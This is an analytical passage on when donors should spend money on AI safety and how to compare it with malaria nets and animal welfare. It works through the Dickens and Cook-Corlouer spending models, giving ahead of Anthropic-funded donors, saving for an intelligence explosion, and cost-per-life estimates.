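Suppose savings grow by a fraction i each year, the chance that transformative AI arrives within the year is h, and the good that a dollar does falls by a fraction w each year as opportunities get worse. Saving a dollar for a year does more good than spending it today if

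**(1 + i) × (1 − h) × (1 − w) > 1**

When all three numbers are small, this is roughly i > h + w. With an 8.5% return and no change in opportunities, the donor should save if the yearly chance of arrival is below 7.8%, and spend if it is higher.

The table converts some of the forecasts from earlier sections into a constant yearly chance. The forecasts are for different events, so the comparison is rough.

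| Forecast | Yearly chance of arrival | Return needed if opportunities stay the same | Return needed if they worsen by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: about 20% by the end of 2039 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 13% |
| Ord: 20% within five years | 4.4% | 4.6% | 16% |
| Greenblatt: 50% within about five years | 13% | 15% | 28% |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end: 35% before 2028 | 31% | 45% | 61% |

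Under the expert panel's forecast, investing in an ordinary portfolio of shares is better than spending now, as long as opportunities don't get much worse. Under the forecast at the other extreme, very few investments are better than spending now.

If leverage is higher when AI arrives early, h in the condition should be the coming year's share of the expected good, not of the probability. With a 10% chance of arrival in the coming year and twice the leverage if it happens, that share is 18%, and the return needed to justify saving rises from 11% to 22%. The condition also changes if grants take time to work. If a project needs two years to produce anything, money given today won't help if AI arrives within those two years, so a donor who waits a year loses only if AI arrives in the third.

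Opportunities can also improve, which makes w negative. Suppose two approaches look equally promising, only one of them works, and a year of results will show which. A dollar saved until then is worth twice as much, so waiting is better even if the chance of arrival is as high as 50%. However, someone has to fund the work that produces those results.

### Dickens's model

The condition compares only two dates, but a donor with a large fund has to plan spending over many years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) treats everyone who funds AI safety as one donor with a fixed sum of money. Once a decade the donor chooses how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research will be enough. If the field hasn't done enough when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it has, humanity survives and the donor spends the remaining money on other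 good things, whose value grows with the logarithm of the amount spent.

The arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under these distributions, a median of 30 years leaves a real chance that AGI takes 300 years. Once AGI is long overdue, its continued absence also suggests that it may still be a long way off.

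| Median arrival date | Best spending schedule |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | A peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The donor should therefore spend faster if timelines are shorter, but no more than 5% a year even with a ten-year median. One reason is that money left over after AGI still has value in the model. In an earlier draft, where only survival counted, the donor spent much faster, sometimes everything at once. So a foundation that exists only to make AI safe should spend faster than the table suggests.

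The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the donor loses nothing by leaving the field small for decades. Its ten-year steps are too long to represent a donor who expects transformative AI in three years. Dickens built the model to test whether the intuition about short timelines holds mathematically, and did not expect the percentages to be right.

In a variant discussed under the post, the donor divides people's time instead of money. If the field starts with 1% of the people it needs, can grow by 20% a year, and expects AGI around 2050, it should spend all its time until 2050 on recruiting and training, and none on safety research. This plan gives up on the half of possible arrival dates that fall before 2050, and it is best only because a field that small would probably fail anyway if AGI came early.

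### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also assume a single funder, but let spending change continuously and divide it between two goods. One is research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people. The other is influence over whoever builds AGI, through personal contacts or through policy. With their central guesses for the inputs, and money measured in millions of dollars, the stocks change each year as follows:

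**Change in money = return × money − research spending − influence spending**

**Change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research**

**Change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence**

The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, describe diminishing returns within a year. Doubling research spending in one year produces only 23% more research, and doubling influence spending increases the influence gained by 15%. The first dollars in any year are extremely productive, so it is never best to stop spending completely.

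Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI systems change. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that listen may lose their importance. Cook and Corlouer set the competition factor, c, to 1 for 2015. They guess that it had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and will eventually reach 0.02, at which point influence would cost 50 times as much as it did in 2015.

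The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of it. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises the average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work irrelevant.

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a percentage of capital per year. The figure in brackets is the improvement over spending a constant 4%, split equally between research and influence.

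| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | about 5% (2% better) |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending on a short timeline and the slowest on a long one because the curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness achieves little at the bottom and a lot in the middle. A funder with 30 years can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the middle, while a funder with eight years has to get as far up the curve as possible straight away.

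Cook and Corlouer estimate that the community was spending at most 3% a year. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 out of $17.8 billion committed to all causes. If at least a sixth of that total was meant for AI, its spending rate on AI was below 3%. That share is an assumption, and if it was smaller, the rate was higher.

The best spending schedule usually improves the chance of success modestly, by 5–15% in relative terms, compared with spending only the investment returns. For example, a 30% chance would become roughly 32–35%.

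In the same model, increasing the assumed starting capital from $4 billion to $4.4 billion raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. The marginal value of the additional $400 million is therefore about 0.38 basis points per million dollars, 26 times the invented rate of 0.0144 used in earlier sections. This estimate is probably much too high, because almost all progress in the model comes from this one funder. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's neglect of other people's research its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.

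There are around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A simulation added a month later is more informative than the central guesses, because it draws nearly all the inputs at random. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Although the simulation used few samples, it suggests that a funder unsure of the inputs should spend much less than 35% but still more than 3%.

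A second version of the model has a single stock of community capacity, made up of people, skills, trust and money. The funder can build up this stock or use it for work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. In this model, the best rate of use is 5–10% of capacity a year if the median AGI arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3% if the median is later. In every case, the heaviest use comes after the most likely arrival date. This follows from the assumption that capacity grows by 20–40% a year, which makes waiting very valuable if AGI arrives late.

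### A warning shortly before arrival

Savings could be especially useful if funders learned that AGI was only months away, a warning Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. They leave fire alarms out of their main results, but find that if the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money over the last six months, the value of the best schedule would rise by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it would rise by 56%.

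In the model, the chance of such a warning slightly favours spending sooner, although one would expect it to favour saving. This is because last-minute money would buy little without existing research and influence to build on. People who already know the problem can still use extra computing time in the final months, but there would hardly be time to set up a new laboratory.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, found a mistake in this part. The value of money spent after the warning, relative to money spent before it, depends on the unit used to measure money, when it should be the same in any unit.

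The mistake comes from using different exponents for the two periods. For example, research spending might be $500 million a year, with an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. In millions of dollars, 500^0.3 is 6.5 and 500^0.05 is 1.4, so spending achieves about a fifth as much after the warning. In billions, 0.5^0.3 is 0.81 and 0.5^0.05 is 0.97, so the same spending achieves more after the warning. The lower exponent was supposed to represent worse returns, but it does so only if spending is greater than one unit.

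Cook accepted the problem but replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning. He added that measuring in millions keeps the amounts well above one, so the effect at least has the intended direction. He proposed keeping the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant, but later wrote that he had not recomputed the results. The gains of 36% and 56% therefore depend on an arbitrary unit and deserve little weight. The simulation should not have this problem, because it uses the same returns before and after the warning.

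Trammell thought the errors he had found were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable, though he considered the approach largely right for someone who controls the whole budget. A donor who controls only part of it also has to predict how the others will react. If they spend quickly, the donor may have good reason to save for the years they leave underfunded. If they are saving, a dollar spent today may be worth more. Cook thought that a single funder was a good enough approximation because people who fund AI safety share a goal, but acknowledged that it might not hold. The approximation fits less well now that Anthropic's staff and founders are about to give in their own ways.

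### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending schedule depends on timelines, the value of a better forecast can be calculated. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to compare a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). A funder who is certain of one forecast and then becomes certain of the other gains by switching to the best schedule for the new forecast.

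The summary gives a gain of 40% for moving from the medium forecast to the short one and 20% for moving the other way. In the worked example, a funder who moves from medium to short raises the chance of success from 17.8% to 21.3%, a gain of 20%, while one who moves from short to medium raises it from 12.7% to 17.2%, a gain of 35%. The difference is larger in the version with a single stock of capacity, at 18% against about 45%. The summary's figures are probably swapped, since Cook also concludes that funders who are very confident of short timelines have the most to gain from checking.

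The asymmetry makes sense because a funder who spends too early cannot get the money back and also loses years of growth on it.

Donors make these gains only if they change their minds completely about which forecast is right. Changing the probability of the short forecast by less than ten percentage points brings almost no gain, and even going from 40% to 60% hardly affects the best spending schedule. Months of further study would therefore be a poor use of time for a donor who gives both forecasts about equal weight. The community was spending less than either forecast justified, so Cook thought a little more spending was right whichever one a donor believed.

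### Inputs from 2022 that no longer hold

Several of the inputs quickly went out of date. The estimate of $4 billion for AI safety came from a total of about $32 billion for effective altruism, including $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. FTX collapsed within weeks of publication, and 15% of the remainder would be about $2.3 billion. The Anthropic pledges have since raised the total, although much of that money will not be available before spring 2027.

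The assumed growth of 20% a year relied on the same fortune. Without it, the community's money would have grown by about 6% a year from 2015 to 2022. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but in Cook and Corlouer's tests that rate was still higher than the community's actual rate.

Forecasts have instead moved closer. In October 2022 the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, and more recent medians are 2030 and 2032. Even the shortest timeline in the table above had a median eight years ahead. A funder who now expects AGI in about five years would need another column for a shorter timeline, probably with higher rates.

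The price of influence has changed too. Cook and Corlouer thought that influencing an AI company by investing in it might cost around $100 million a year. Anthropic is now worth about $1.5 trillion, so that sum would buy a negligible stake. If influence is now very expensive, more of the money should go to research or to channels of influence that don't depend on owning shares.

Nobody has published a version with all of these inputs corrected. Shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster, but slower growth is a reason to spend more slowly, so the old percentages can't be adjusted by rough estimate. The 3% is equally hard to update because most of the promised money still belongs to people who have not decided where to give it.

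### Giving before other donors arrive

Other donors are about to give much more, which may be the best reason to give early, but the single-funder models leave this out. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) explains why he was considering donating some of his savings, on top of the half of his income he normally gives.

Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Giving half in each year brings the totals to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Giving everything now brings them to $1.2 million and $10 million, which is 9% more this year and only 1% less next year. Kaufman especially favours gifts that help an organisation prepare to use more money later. He regrets not having given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder began supporting it.

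Kaufman's argument depends on returns diminishing within each year. Under the logarithmic rule for safety research, only the total spent before transformative AI arrives matters, so the year in which a dollar is spent makes no difference. But there are good reasons to think returns do diminish within each year, since a laboratory can't make up for a year of low funding by hiring three times as many people in the next. If returns are logarithmic in each year's spending, a dollar in his example does about nine times as much good now as next year, and no ordinary investment would grow enough to make up the difference.

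Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail, take a long time to list its shares, or have employees who preferred other causes. The median listing date on a prediction market at the time was June 2027. Anthropic listed in November 2026, at about five times the valuation he mentioned, so the main uncertainty now is what the owners will do with their shares.

The argument holds even if that is quite uncertain. Suppose there is a 24% chance, the figure invented earlier, that Anthropic money reaches a particular project in time and raises its funding from $1 million to $10 million. Otherwise, its funding stays at $1 million. A dollar next year is then worth 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.76 × 1, or 78% of a dollar today, so w in the break-even condition is about 22%.

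The next table combines this with an 8.5% return, which is roughly what American shares have earned historically.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Value of saving a dollar for a year, no new donors expected | Value with a 24% chance of new donors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (expert panel) | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 13% (Greenblatt) | 0.94 | 0.74 |

If new donors are reasonably likely, the short- and long-timeline forecasts both favour giving now, so a donor to this project doesn't need to settle the dispute about timelines first. Without new donors, the two forecasts lead to different decisions.

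There is much less reason to hurry for projects that the new donors will probably avoid, such as campaigns to pause AI. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) still urges smaller donors to give quickly to neglected projects that the very large funders won't start, because it predicts that the new money will come slowly and unevenly. It argues confidently that donors should give earlier, but less confidently about how much earlier.

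A charity's capacity limits how much a donor can usefully give now. If Kaufman's charity can use only $1.1 million well this year, the second $100,000 stays in its bank account until next year. The money is still being saved, but it earns the bank's interest rate and the donor can no longer give it elsewhere. The extra gift may still be worthwhile if it allows the charity to sign a lease or offer permanent contracts. Otherwise, the donor can pay for things whose shortage limits spending, such as managers and grant evaluators, and save the rest.

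### Saving for the period of fastest progress

Some people expect most of the opportunities to come once AI systems are doing AI research and progress becomes very rapid, a period often called an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should spend most of their money during that period. They think that investments that profit from AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that markets have not yet priced this in.

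They argue that money would still be useful when AGI arrives, because it could then buy AI labour without the delays of hiring. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains, for instance by paying for AI labour to research pandemic defences, information security or the inner workings of AI systems. If they are right, h in the break-even condition would be the chance of passing the point of no return, which might be lower than the chance that AGI arrives, and w might be strongly negative.

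In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might spend about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) thinks 30–50% would be better, because future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so it will grow as fast as anyone's savings. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the philanthropic money in the field. If they wait until their $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year expected from other donors may have grown to $1 trillion, and their share will be 1%.

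This objection is very strong if the good done grows with the logarithm of each year's total giving. A tenfold rise in everyone's savings makes each donor ten times richer but cuts the value of a dollar to a tenth, so the two effects cancel. A donor gains from saving only by earning a higher return than other donors do. MacAskill's case is stronger if AI workers make it possible to spend almost any amount well, so that returns diminish much more slowly than they do now.

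Carol N also doubts that people will still have much influence by then, and thinks that waiting to hand billions of dollars to AI systems comes close to letting AI take over. Organisations need calendar time to learn what works and earn trust, and donors need practice in giving large sums. Forethought shares part of this concern. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on a series of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up. He also makes an exception for grants that prepare the field to spend more later, which Kaufman also favours.

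A commenter on Carol N's piece quotes a harsher reply from Zvi, who expects late money to be nearly useless because by then either it will be too late to prevent disaster, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N answers that MacAskill gives more weight to how good the future is if humanity survives. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a takeover has more reason to spend before advanced AI arrives, but one who mainly wants to influence what people do with it may still have a lot to pay for afterward.

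Donors who save may also change their minds before they give. Forethought suggests handing money irrevocably to an independent foundation with fixed purposes, which protects against this but makes mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can give everything they have without running out of good projects.

### Patient giving

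Trammell is best known in this debate for arguing for patient philanthropy. Interest rates are above zero partly because most people prefer to have things sooner. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live doesn't share that preference, and can profit from other people's impatience by investing now and giving more later, perhaps after a century. At 7% a year, money grows 868-fold in 100 years.

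Bouchard (2025) points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that the recipients can invest too. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly and they put it in an index fund returning 7%, it would grow as fast as if the donor had invested it there. If most of them would rather spend it now, a donor needs a reason to overrule them by saving it. The objection is weaker against saving for safety research, because a laboratory that receives money today usually has to spend it on today's questions.

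Short timelines are a bigger problem for donors who save to give later. If the expert panel's forecast is extended at the same yearly rate, there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived after 30 years. Savings growing at 7% a year would be worth 7.6 times as much by then, so the expected value of a dollar saved is about 4.5 dollars. On Greenblatt's forecast, the chance is under 2% and the expected value is 12 cents.

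Even a small chance of a long wait can appear to justify saving if the wait is long enough. A participant in the discussion on *aaboyles's Shortform* argues that a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe soon could be enough to justify it, provided that donors can influence the futures in which that happens and that those futures matter enormously. The arithmetic seems to work at first, since 1% of 868 is still more than eight.

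But this assumes that the last dollar in 2126 is as useful as the first one today. If opportunities worsened by just 6.5% a year, that would cancel a 7% return. Other people will also be richer in a century and have more to spend on the same problems, and the foundation might lose its money or abandon its purpose before then. For the donor who relies on the expert panel's forecast, a decline of about 5% a year would cancel the gain over 30 years.

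Long-term saving could still be right for someone who cares mainly about the world in 2126. For a donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI, saving makes sense only if transformative AI is decades away and the field will still be short of money when it arrives.

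## Comparing AI research with other causes

A donor who has decided when to give may still do more good by funding something other than AI research, such as malaria nets or campaigns to get hens out of cages. To choose among these, the donor needs some way to compare reducing risk by a basis point with saving a child's life or sparing a hen a year in a cage.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

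Many donors start with a rough method that rates a whole cause on three factors. Scale is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that gets solved when resources rise by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises resources. If a donor measures them this way, the factors multiply to the marginal value, because the middle units cancel:

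**Good per extra dollar = (good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)**

The earlier safety example, with total spending of $2 billion and 0.2 percentage points of risk removed per doubling, can be written in this form. Suppose the total risk from AI is 10%, which is also an invented figure. Solving 1% of the problem then removes 10 basis points of risk and saves 8.2 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. Raising spending by 1% removes 0.29 basis points, or 0.029% of the problem. An extra million dollars raises spending by 0.05%. Multiplying these three factors gives about 11,800 lives saved per million dollars, the same as multiplying the 0.0144 basis points that the million dollars removes by 820,000 lives per basis point.

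The assumed 10% risk does not affect this result. If the risk were 20%, solving 1% of the problem would save twice as many lives, but the same research would solve half as large a share of the problem. A donor who scores each factor separately from one to ten can easily miss this and raise the score for scale without lowering the score for tractability. Donors can make the same mistake with neglectedness. Counting the safety staff at AI companies makes the field look less neglected, but it also makes a 1% rise in resources a larger sum, which should achieve more.

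Low spending is also weaker evidence of high marginal value than the method implies. Dividing by total spending is right if returns are logarithmic, but in routine work a dollar may achieve as much in a well-funded field as in a poorly funded one. Some fields also receive little funding because nobody has a good idea of what to do in them.

The biggest problem is that donors fund particular projects, and projects within a cause differ enormously. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, points out in its *Frequently asked questions* that a cause can score highly on all three factors and still contain work that does net harm. The best use of $100,000 may also differ from the best use of $500,000. According to Rethink Priorities, 98% of effective altruists' work on setting priorities in 2025 went into dividing money between causes and then comparing projects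 within each, while only 2% went into comparing projects across causes.

### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction by the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or their equivalent, that an additional $1,000 would prevent at current funding levels. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

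Users enter a range of values for each input. For a campaign to help farmed animals, the inputs include the number of animals, the share the campaign would reach, how much their lives would improve and the cost. The model then discounts the result for the chance that the animals are not sentient and for their capacity for welfare. For work on existential risk, the inputs include the yearly risk of extinction in different eras and the size of the future population. For global health, Rethink Priorities took estimates from evaluators such as GiveWell and added a range around each.

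The model draws 150,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculates a result for each. In each run, it also randomly selects whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. Users can therefore see how often the money achieves nothing, which they could not see if the model multiplied every result by the chance of success.

The leading animal projects had much higher expected value than the leading global health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty. Projects to reduce existential risk had higher expected value than both if the model counted the long-term future, but 150,000 runs were too few to measure by how much. The average was positive in some attempts and negative in others, and became stable only after billions of runs. Nearly all the value came from rare runs in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads through space. The results depended most on the time until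 extinction and the speed of that expansion, and nobody has a good way to estimate either. The model therefore counts only the next thousand years by default.

It also draws most inputs independently, which may be a serious flaw. Rethink Priorities gives the example that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, reducing existential risk could come out as massively harmful. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

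*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) describes a fund that uses a successor model to divide donations among eight other funds, including one for global health run by GiveWell and one for AI safety run by Longview Philanthropy. Its first payout was more than $700,000. The model scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which are combinations of moral weights, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the facts. It then allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as its share grows. A commenter on the announcement put the share for animal welfare at 46%.

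The scores reflect the value of additional funding only to the extent that their inputs do. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities explains that the best estimates available for animal charities were averages of past spending. For The Humane League's campaigns against cages, Duffy combined an outside evaluator's estimate of 11 hens helped per dollar with the charity's own figure of 2. The charity's figure did not account for reforms that the campaigns had brought forward, so Duffy multiplied it by 6 to 15, then cut it by 70% as a rough guess at how much less the next dollar achieves. The result was 10 hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among AI, nuclear and biological risks than in the rest of its allocation.

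### The cost per life

In the two-timeline example, $10 million of additional research reduced risk by an expected 0.094 basis points. If half of a $10 million grant is additional, the grant reduces risk by 0.047 basis points, which saves about 38,000 lives in expectation, or one life for about $260.

GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, provides the usual figure for comparison. It estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets in 2022–2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average. On these figures, safety research saves about 21 times as many lives per dollar.

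The two tie if each additional $10 million of research removes 0.0044 basis points, one twenty-first of what the example assumes. On the returns curve, this means that doubling total spending would remove about 1 basis point on the short timeline and 5 on the long one, compared with the 20 and 100 assumed in the example.

Some other choices narrow the gap. A summary of GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* reports a 2024 estimate of $3,000 per life for malaria medicine in Nigeria, which puts research ahead by a factor of about 12. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe would have lived another 40, the factor of 21 falls to 14. The gap could also be wider, because $5,500 is an average and saving the next life may cost more.

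Capabilities research does badly in the same comparison. In the earlier example, a million dollars saved at most about 60 lives, a cost of at least about $16,000 per life, even if the whole grant is additional.

Every input on the AI side of this calculation is invented except the number of people alive. No experiment measures the decisive input, how much a given amount of research lowers the probability of catastrophe, because researchers cannot compare a world that received a safety grant with one that did not. The malaria estimate also contains judgements, but people can check most of its parts. A month's course of the medicine costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 courses, so $3,000 covers about 500 children for a season. About 70% of malaria deaths fall within that season, and the medicine prevents an estimated 46% of them. Researchers can test the medicine's effect by comparing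 children who took it with children who did not.

### Guesses that differ by orders of magnitude

The example uses only one set of guesses. The next table keeps the same population and additional share but uses the effects implied by two models from earlier sections.

| Source of the estimate | Basis points removed per additional $1 million | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 0.0000012 | $2 million |
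| Tie with malaria nets | 0.00044 | $5,500 |
| Two-timeline example | 0.0094 | $260 |
| Cook and Corlouer's model | 0.38 | $6 |

The highest and lowest costs differ by a factor of about 300,000. Jones's model covers a whole country's spending and Cook and Corlouer's includes only one funder, so neither is a good guide to a typical grant. But nobody can show that the right number lies near the middle of the table.

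A donor who distrusts all such estimates has good reason to prefer nets. The usual reply is that the donor only has to give the example a reasonable chance of being right. If there is a 5% chance that the $260 figure is right and a 95% chance that the research achieves nothing, the expected cost is $5,200 per life, still slightly less than for nets.

Averaging the three estimates gives most of the influence to the highest one. A donor who trusted them equally would calculate a cost of about $19 per life, but about 98% of the expected benefit would come from Cook and Corlouer's estimate, which is probably much too high.

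### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

GiveWell (2017) quotes literature from Nothing But Nets that told donors a $10 net could save a life. GiveWell puts the cost of a net at about $6, so at $5,500 per life, saving one life takes more than 900 nets. A donor who picked the charity with the lowest advertised cost per life would have picked the one with the most exaggerated claim.

Choosing the grant with the highest estimated value favours causes where the estimates are poor, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a donor estimates the value of ten equally good grants, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The top-ranked grant will usually look about 30 times better than it really is. If the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5, it would usually look less than twice as good as it really is.

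A donor can correct for this by moving each estimate towards what is typical. If grants and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and the donor expresses each estimate as a multiple of a typical grant's value, then

**Corrected estimate = estimate^k, where k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)**

Here τ is how much grants truly differ and σ is how large the errors in the estimates are, both on a log scale. Suppose a typical safety grant does as much good as nets, safety grants truly differ by a factor of about three, and the estimates are wrong by a factor of about ten. Then k is 0.19, and the factor of 21 shrinks to 1.8.

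That figure is the median of the donor's corrected estimate. The average is higher, at 2.9, because the grant may still be excellent. If safety grants truly differ by a factor of ten, the median is 4.6 and the average is 17, so the correction hardly matters to a donor who maximises expected value. The size of the correction depends on how much safety grants really vary, which nobody has the data to estimate.

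The correction cannot reverse the ranking in this example, because any multiple above one stays above one. Nets rank higher only if the donor starts from the view that a typical safety grant is worse than nets. That view may be reasonable, but it is a claim about safety research, and the donor needs some argument for it beyond the uncertainty of the estimates.

### Research that may do harm

The calculation so far assumes that research can only help. But a safety grant can also speed up AI or lead a company to release a system it would have held back, as earlier sections described. In a comment on the fund's launch announcement, Nick Laing notes that people still dispute whether those who have worked on AI risk have done good or harm so far.

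If a grant has a chance h of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected benefit is multiplied by 1 − 2h. At h = 30%, the cost per life rises from $260 to $650. Nets become equally cost-effective only when h reaches about 48%, at which point the donor can barely tell whether the grant helps. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, this threshold falls to 24%.

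The second limit is not hard to reach for some grants. A donor who thinks a project has a one in four chance of backfiring badly should fund malaria nets instead, however large the stakes, because higher stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

Other causes can have unintended effects too. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the announcement, argues that hens outside cages need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. If those insects matter, the effect on them could be larger than the effect on the hens, and Grilo does not know whether it is good or bad. Duffy replied that Rethink Priorities leaves such effects out because it is deeply uncertain about their size and direction. A donor who rejects AI research because it might do harm therefore has to decide how far to apply the same concern to other causes.

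### Betting on small probabilities

The $10 million grant has roughly a 1 in 213,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The same money spent on bed nets, at $5,500 per life saved, would save about 1,800 people, and the donor could be nearly certain of saving many. Plenty of thoughtful people would choose the nets even if they accepted every number in the calculation.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes that people often call risk aversion. The first is a dislike of one's own money achieving nothing or doing harm, and the second is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. Both favour malaria nets. The third is an aversion to the worst outcomes for the world, which favours work on catastrophes because it gives extra weight to the case in which everyone dies. Caution is therefore not a reason to avoid AI research unless the donor specifies which kind they mean.

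The new model can represent some of this. One of its risk profiles, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, gives the best 2.5% of simulated results less weight the more extreme they are. Rethink Priorities concedes that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would change the results. If the top 2.5% were ignored completely, the estimated value of the $10 million grant would be zero.

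But the size of the probability depends on how much of the work the donor counts. One household's taxes pay for a few centimetres of a flood barrier, and those centimetres have a negligible chance of saving the town, yet few people would call the barrier a reckless bet. In the two-timeline example, a government that doubled the whole field's spending would have a chance of between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100 of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who cares about what the field achieves has little reason to refuse to fund a small part of it. This reply does not persuade people who care about the difference they personally make, and it fails if the probability for the whole field is also tiny.

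### Animals and future people

Animal charities may be the strongest alternative, depending on how much an animal's welfare counts. At $260 per life and 40 remaining years per person, safety research costs $6.50 per year of human life. At 10 hens per dollar, and assuming that each hen benefits for one year (an invented figure), campaigns against cages improve 65 hen-years for the same $6.50. The campaigns do more good than the research if a hen's year outside a cage is worth more than about 1.5% of a year of human life, and more good than nets if it is worth more than about 0.1%.

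Opinions about such weights vary more than that. The Donor Compass, a public quiz based on the Rethink Priorities model, has an option for people who think animals matter much less than humans, which sets a shrimp's weight at 0.1% of a human's. Grilo thinks it is also reasonable to weight animals by their number of neurons, which would make a shrimp's weight about one millionth of a human's.

People who give animals a large share of their donations point to the enormous number of farmed animals and the low cost of helping each one. Rethink Priorities notes that the results are also easier to observe than those of safety research. Those who give little to animals reply that the comparison depends on a number nobody can measure, a complaint people also make about AI research. Attitudes to risk do not settle the disagreement either. According to Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*,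 one kind of risk aversion favours helping insects, which are numerous but may not be sentient, while two other kinds favour helping chickens and humans.

Laing worried that the researchers' backgrounds had influenced the fund's allocation. By Laing's count, half of the team had advocated for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities answered that these researchers were not the main contributors and that global health staff had reviewed the assumptions. He added that supporters of each cause accuse the organisation of favouring the other two, and asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong. That is a fair request, but the model relies on so many judgements that a small bias in each could add up to a large one without being noticeable in any single input.

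Counting future generations has the opposite effect, since it can multiply the value of preventing extinction many times over and usually adds much less to the value of nets or cage-free campaigns. In the new model, giving even a little weight to effects more than 500 years away can make the funds for catastrophic risks outscore everything else. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, therefore count nothing beyond 100 years. The others rely on the idea that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". Duffy acknowledges that this idea may be wrong and calls relying on it a weakness of the model.

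### Funding bars and separate budgets

A funder with one budget can apply the same funding bar to all its programmes. The bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant. If the worst grant in one programme does less good per dollar than the best rejected proposal in another, moving money from the first to the second does more good.

GiveWell uses a cost-effectiveness bar to choose among global health programmes. It may, for example, fund only programmes that it estimates do at least ten times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, a fixed reference value whose calculation assumes a person living on $2.15 a day. The bar depends partly on how much money GiveWell expects to have. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. If GiveWell receives more money than it can spend on programmes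 above the bar, it will have to lower the bar or hold the money back.

Applying the same bar to nets and AI research would have extreme results. On the example's figures and the logarithmic rule, a funder would fund only safety research until total spending was 21 times as high, or $42 billion on the short timeline and about $420 billion on the long one. If the true effect of safety research were slightly below the level at which it ties with nets, the same funder would give it nothing.

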